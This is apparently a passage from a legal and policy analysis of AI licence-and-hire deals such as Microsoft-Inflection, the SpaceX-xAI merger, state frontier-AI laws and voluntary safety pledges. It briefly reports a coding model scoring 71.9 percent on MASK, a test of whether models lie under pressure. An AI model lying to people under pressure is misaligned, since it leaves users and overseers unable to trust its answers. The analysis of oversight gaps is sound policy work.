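Mustafa Suleyman, one of DeepMind's founders, started the AI lab Inflection in 2022 with Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman. Inflection trained its own language models and ran Pi, a chatbot designed to be a friendly companion. On March 19, 2024, Microsoft announced that it had hired Suleyman, Simonyan and several of their colleagues. Britain's competition authority understood that almost the whole team had moved. Its decision, CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), describes four contracts that accompanied the job offers:

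1. Microsoft received a non-exclusive license to Inflection's intellectual property as it stood on the day of the agreement.
2. Inflection and its shareholders waived any claims against Microsoft for recruiting the staff.
3. Microsoft enlarged a line of credit it had already given Inflection and removed restrictions on how Inflection could spend the money.
4. Microsoft lent some of the former employees back to Inflection for a transition period.

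The CMA removed the price from its published decision, but MSPoweruser's *UK's CMA greenlights Microsoft's hire of Inflection top AI minds* put the deal at $650 million.

Inflection kept Pi, its models and its intellectual property, and could license them to anyone. It appointed a new chief executive and turned to business customers. By August 2024 it was planning to limit free use of Pi to save computing power. Microsoft told the CMA it had not wanted to buy the whole company because it already had a chatbot and did not need Pi's users or another trademark.

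An AI deal that combines a technology license with job offers can avoid the US merger notification system, which covers large purchases of voting shares or assets. An exclusive license usually counts as an asset, but a non-exclusive license or a job offer does not.

Under British law, the substance of a deal matters, so the CMA asked whether Microsoft had acquired an "enterprise", meaning at least part of a business's activities. Microsoft argued that it had acquired only "bare assets". It said that each employee had chosen to resign, that no offer depended on anyone else's acceptance, and that Inflection still controlled its own products. Microsoft said it had taken the license so that its new staff could use what they knew without the risk of a lawsuit.

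The CMA disagreed. AI technology quickly becomes obsolete unless somebody keeps developing it, so the CMA regarded the development team as the core of the business. Together, the team and the license let Microsoft continue Inflection's plans for consumer products. The CMA added that hiring a team with relevant know-how could count as a merger even if the buyer acquired no other assets.

The CMA also needed to show that Microsoft and Inflection together had at least a quarter of some British market. It found they had more than 25 percent of visits to chatbot websites, of which Inflection contributed at most five percentage points. The CMA reached that total by counting OpenAI's ChatGPT as Microsoft's, because it thought Microsoft could influence OpenAI's policy. A buyer without a popular chatbot might have escaped review.

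On September 4, 2024, the CMA cleared the deal. Pi had few users and had failed to attract many more, and competitors said they could copy its emotional style if customers came to value it. The CMA applied a competition test, so it had no reason to ask what would happen to Inflection's safety practices.

Other European authorities did not review the deal. Seven EU countries had asked the European Commission to examine it, but they withdrew their requests after the EU's highest court ruled in the Illumina case that the Commission could not accept such referrals. Germany's competition authority considered the deal a merger but found that Inflection did too little business in Germany for a review.

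The deal shows a weakness in any safety commitment that binds only the start-up. In July 2023 Inflection and six other companies, including Microsoft, made voluntary safety promises to the White House. Inflection's promises did not apply to its former researchers' work at Microsoft, but little was lost because Microsoft had made the same promises. If Inflection had also given a safety board a veto over its releases, the board would have kept its veto over Pi but had no say over what the same researchers built at Microsoft.

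Founders cannot solve this by forbidding their staff to leave, and California does not enforce most agreements not to work for a competitor. They could instead write the safety commitment into the license, so that the licensee needs the board's approval to release a model built with the technology. Inflection had something to bargain with because Microsoft wanted both a license and a waiver of legal claims. A buyer could still refuse the license and risk being sued.

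### Google, Meta and Nvidia

Three larger deals, involving Character.AI, Scale AI and Groq, followed a similar pattern. Like Inflection, Character.AI developed language models. Scale AI prepares data for training models, and Groq designs chips for running them.

| Deal | Reported price | Who moved | What stayed behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Character.AI, August 2024 | About $2.7 billion | Both founders and part of the research team | The chatbot service and most of the staff |
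| Meta and Scale AI, June 2025 | About $14.3 billion | The chief executive, Alexandr Wang, and some colleagues | The data business, in which Meta took a 49 percent non-voting stake |
| Nvidia and Groq, December 2025 | About $20 billion | The founder, Jonathan Ross, and other senior staff | The company and its cloud service |

Meta's deal differs most from the Inflection model because Meta bought shares. But purchases of non-voting shares are also exempt from US notification. Companies with such an exemption don't have to file in advance, but the agencies can still investigate the deal and sue over it.

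In January 2026 Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, told Bloomberg that the agency was beginning to examine whether companies used these deals to avoid merger review. No authority appears to have imposed conditions on any of the four deals. If US agencies start to treat the deals as mergers, they will still apply a competition test, so the deals would get more scrutiny, but a safety condition would not be much more likely.

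### SpaceX and xAI

Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought his AI lab xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, in February 2026. Semafor's *Musk merges xAI and SpaceX to form $1.2T company* (2026) put the value of the combined business at $1.25 trillion. The sale probably needed very little approval, even though it was a full acquisition of a leading lab.

Under US rules, companies do not have to notify the agencies of a merger if the same person already holds at least half the votes in both. SpaceX's filing for its stock market listing showed that Musk controlled the company with about 85 percent of the votes, according to Fortune (2026). If he also held at least half the votes in xAI, the purchase was exempt. The timing fits an exemption, because a notifiable deal normally has to wait 30 days, and Berg (2026), in *Gibson Dunn, Sullivan & Cromwell Lead SpaceX, XAI Merger*, reported that Musk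 announced the acquisition on February 2 as something SpaceX had already done. However, the companies could instead have filed quietly beforehand. EU law also does not treat a reorganization under one controlling owner as a merger.

The other authorities with power over buyers had little basis to intervene. CFIUS cannot review a purchase by an American company, and xAI had no charitable owner for an attorney general to supervise.

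Musk's other deals suggest that common control made the difference. SpaceX had to complete regulatory procedures before buying the AI coding company Cursor for $60 billion, according to SatNews' *SpaceX Finalizes Regulatory Procedures to Close $60 Billion Acquisition* (2026). A merger between SpaceX and Tesla, in which Musk holds well under half the shares, might need clearance from the EU and China, according to Dina's *SpaceX-Tesla merger may need a 20% premium and EU and China clearance* (2026).

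No safety condition on SpaceX's purchase of xAI has become public. Buyers usually make such promises to win over a reluctant seller or regulator, and SpaceX faced neither. Musk had once doubted that Google would limit its own power, but he controlled both SpaceX and xAI, so any limit he sought as the seller would have restricted him as the buyer.

An owner with enough votes can end a company's benefit corporation status without selling the company. xAI had already given up that status before its sale. Musk founded the lab in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, with a duty to consider the public good. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had dropped the status by May 2024, a few months after Musk sued OpenAI for abandoning its nonprofit mission.

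### What happened to xAI's safety framework

xAI published one version of its safety framework a month before the sale and another five months after it. The two documents are xAI (2025) and xAI (2026).

| | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main risks | Malicious use and loss of control | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation |
| Answers to restricted biology and chemistry questions | Fewer than 1 in 20 | No number |
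| Dishonesty on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure | Less than 1 in 2 | No number |
| Other named tests | Four, covering virology, laboratory work, weapons knowledge and hacking | None |
| Rule for release | xAI balances various factors, and benefits may outweigh a risk that a test identifies | xAI must first judge the risks acceptable |
| Thieves that security measures should stop | Non-state actors | Also insiders and state-sponsored actors |

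The newer framework improves on the earlier one by covering more risks, promising a full assessment at least once a year, and allowing public release only if xAI judges the risks acceptable. It also answers an earlier criticism, at least on paper. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks, had noted in its *AI Safety Index* (2025), a comparison of AI companies, that xAI set numerical thresholds without specifying what would happen if a model crossed them.

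But under its 2026 framework, xAI decides what counts as acceptable without a published number that anyone can compare with a model's score. The old numbers had let outsiders catch xAI breaking its own rule. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, reports that xAI published the 50 percent limit on dishonesty in August 2025 and a week later released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent. xAI argued that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding.

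The old limit may have provided very little safety. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that MASK had almost nothing to do with the kind of misalignment that could cause a catastrophe. The limit was also generous, since it let a model lie in almost half of the tests. Even so, it was a good way to check whether xAI kept its word, and that check was lost when xAI dropped the limit.

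SpaceX may have had nothing to do with these changes. Much of the new framework's vocabulary comes from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, so xAI probably rewrote the document at least partly to satisfy European rules. Musk also controlled xAI before and after the sale.

xAI's safety staffing is also in doubt. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI and lowered the company's grade from D to F and its rank from fourth to seventh. The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, before the new framework appeared, and xAI was among the companies that did not return its survey, so a team could exist without outsiders knowing about it. OpenAI's grade also fell in the same period, without a change of owner.

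Investors were another possible source of pressure. In May 2026, a group that included former OpenAI staff warned SpaceX's prospective shareholders of "unpriced risks" from xAI's safety record, according to an article on the advocacy group Encode's website. New shareholders could sell their stock, but they could not outvote Musk.

SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the prospectus for its listing, warns that laws such as California's and New York's could "delay or halt deployment of new systems" or force the company to change or withdraw features. These laws apply to xAI because of the models it develops, regardless of who owns it.

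### Duties that stay with the developer

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to companies that have trained or started to train a frontier model (Mayer Brown, 2025). A frontier model is one that takes more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. The strictest requirements apply to large developers, whose revenue, including their affiliates' revenue, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

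California requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. The developer must also publish a report on each new frontier model before offering it to outsiders. It must send the state an assessment of catastrophic risks from its own use of its models, normally every three months, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and it may not punish certain employees who report serious dangers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

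SB 53 has no special rule for successors or changes of control, and in most sales it does not need one. If a buyer acquires a lab's shares, the lab is still the company that trained the models, so it keeps its duties. The sale may increase those duties, because the law counts affiliates' revenue. A lab with $50 million in revenue would become a large developer once it belonged to Microsoft. In a license-and-hire deal, the buyer takes on its own duties when it starts training a frontier model, whoever used to employ the researchers.

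The gap applies to a company that buys a finished model and only sells access to it. That company has neither trained the model nor started to, so on a literal reading it is not the model's developer. The seller is still the developer but may no longer control the model. Few buyers would stay in this gap for long, because a company that pays billions for a frontier model will probably want to train the next one.

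New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Under the version that the legislature passed in June 2025, if a developer transferred all its intellectual property rights in a model, the recipient became responsible as the developer. This would have covered an outright sale of a model but not Microsoft's license from Inflection, because Inflection kept its rights. The state later amended the act to bring it closer to California's, so the 2025 wording is more useful as a template for drafting than as a guide to current duties. New York gives large developers only 72 hours to report a critical incident, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

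Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster noted in July 2026 that it is the first state law to require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, which begin in 2028. The audits fill a large gap in the other two laws, which leave most of the checking to the developer.

Congress could override all three laws. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, and Gallagher notes that the recommendation included no federal requirement for safety frameworks to replace them.

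### What a safety board would add

The California law does not assign anyone to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. According to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), it relies on transparency and risk management and creates no new liability for the harm a model causes. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), called it a "very light-touch approach".

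The developer also writes the framework it must follow. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but it doesn't need anyone's permission. A new owner could therefore remove a lab's strictest rule and comply with the law by explaining why. Gallagher describes how Anthropic published a separate, less detailed framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept its main safety policy voluntary. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped that policy's central promise, which was to pause development if it could not meet its own safety thresholds.

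There is a reasonable case for leaving the details to developers. Gallagher cites the policy analyst Dean Ball, who argues that AI is changing too quickly for legislators to identify the best standards. A law that fixed the tests in 2025 might have required every lab to keep running tests that newer models had made obsolete.

A negotiated safety board could respond to new risks without waiting for a legislature. Under the specimen clause, the board would examine a particular model and could refuse its release, and the owner could not change the board's powers on its own. State law, by contrast, applies even if the founders didn't ask for any safety commitments. It also continues to apply after a second or third sale, and a public official can enforce it without being a party to the contract.

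Founders could combine the sale contract with state law by requiring the lab to include the board's veto over model releases in its published safety framework. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so California's attorney general could act if the lab released a model without the board's approval. The contract would also have to forbid changes to that part of the framework without the board's consent, or the buyer could delete it after closing.

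The fine alone would be a weak deterrent. In the earlier example, an unapproved launch was worth $200 million to the buyer, 200 times California's maximum penalty for one violation. The attorney general's investigation and the publicity would matter more than the fine.

### Voluntary pledges

An AI company can also make safety commitments that no contract or law backs. In 2023, the White House obtained eight such commitments from leading AI companies, including testing models before release, protecting model weights and reporting on risks. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) examined what 16 signatories had done.

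They broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in material the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent and Apple lowest with 13 percent. The buyers in the license-and-hire deals scored higher than the start-ups. Microsoft got 73 percent and Inflection 37, while Meta got 67 percent and Scale AI 37. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives two averages for that commitment, 17 and 22.9 percent, but its individual scores fit the lower figure.

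These scores measure disclosure more than compliance. A company that protected its model weights well but didn't disclose this scored zero, even though only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. Some companies also scored points without doing anything. Fourteen got full marks for labeling AI-generated sound and images, in many cases because they made no models that produce either. Inflection was one of only two companies to get credit for empowering its trust and safety team, although almost all its staff had left for Microsoft nine months before the cutoff.

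The study also cannot show whether the pledges changed anything, since a company might have tested its models anyway. Wang and colleagues blame the commitments' vagueness and the lack of any way to monitor them. They recommend precise promises that the public can verify, a standard much like the Takeover Panel's test for a binding undertaking.

Later evidence shows that AI companies can weaken their safety commitments without a change of ownership. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that some commitments had become weaker over time without a clear justification. According to the Future of Life Institute, by mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger limit. Some now made a pause depend on what competitors did.

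In September 2026 the White House obtained new promises from AI companies in the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, give oversight staff enough authority, hire independent auditors, and have an independent board committee review progress. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it.

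The commitments originally had no deadlines, but in early December the companies agreed to those listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

| Deadline | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
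| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to convene independent directors, as a committee, to check whether the company is keeping its promises |

The dates make the pledges easier to check, because outsiders can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor. But the auditor has no deadline for finishing its work, and a company can satisfy the last item by trying to arrange a meeting. The agreement also lets the companies ignore an auditor's findings.

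By the first deadline, xAI is meant to have a team responsible for safety, which nobody appears to have required when SpaceX bought it. It is unclear which company made the promise, because Duball lists xAI among the signatories and Stan lists SpaceX. The difference hardly matters in a voluntary pledge, but in a contract it would determine whether the parent company was bound.
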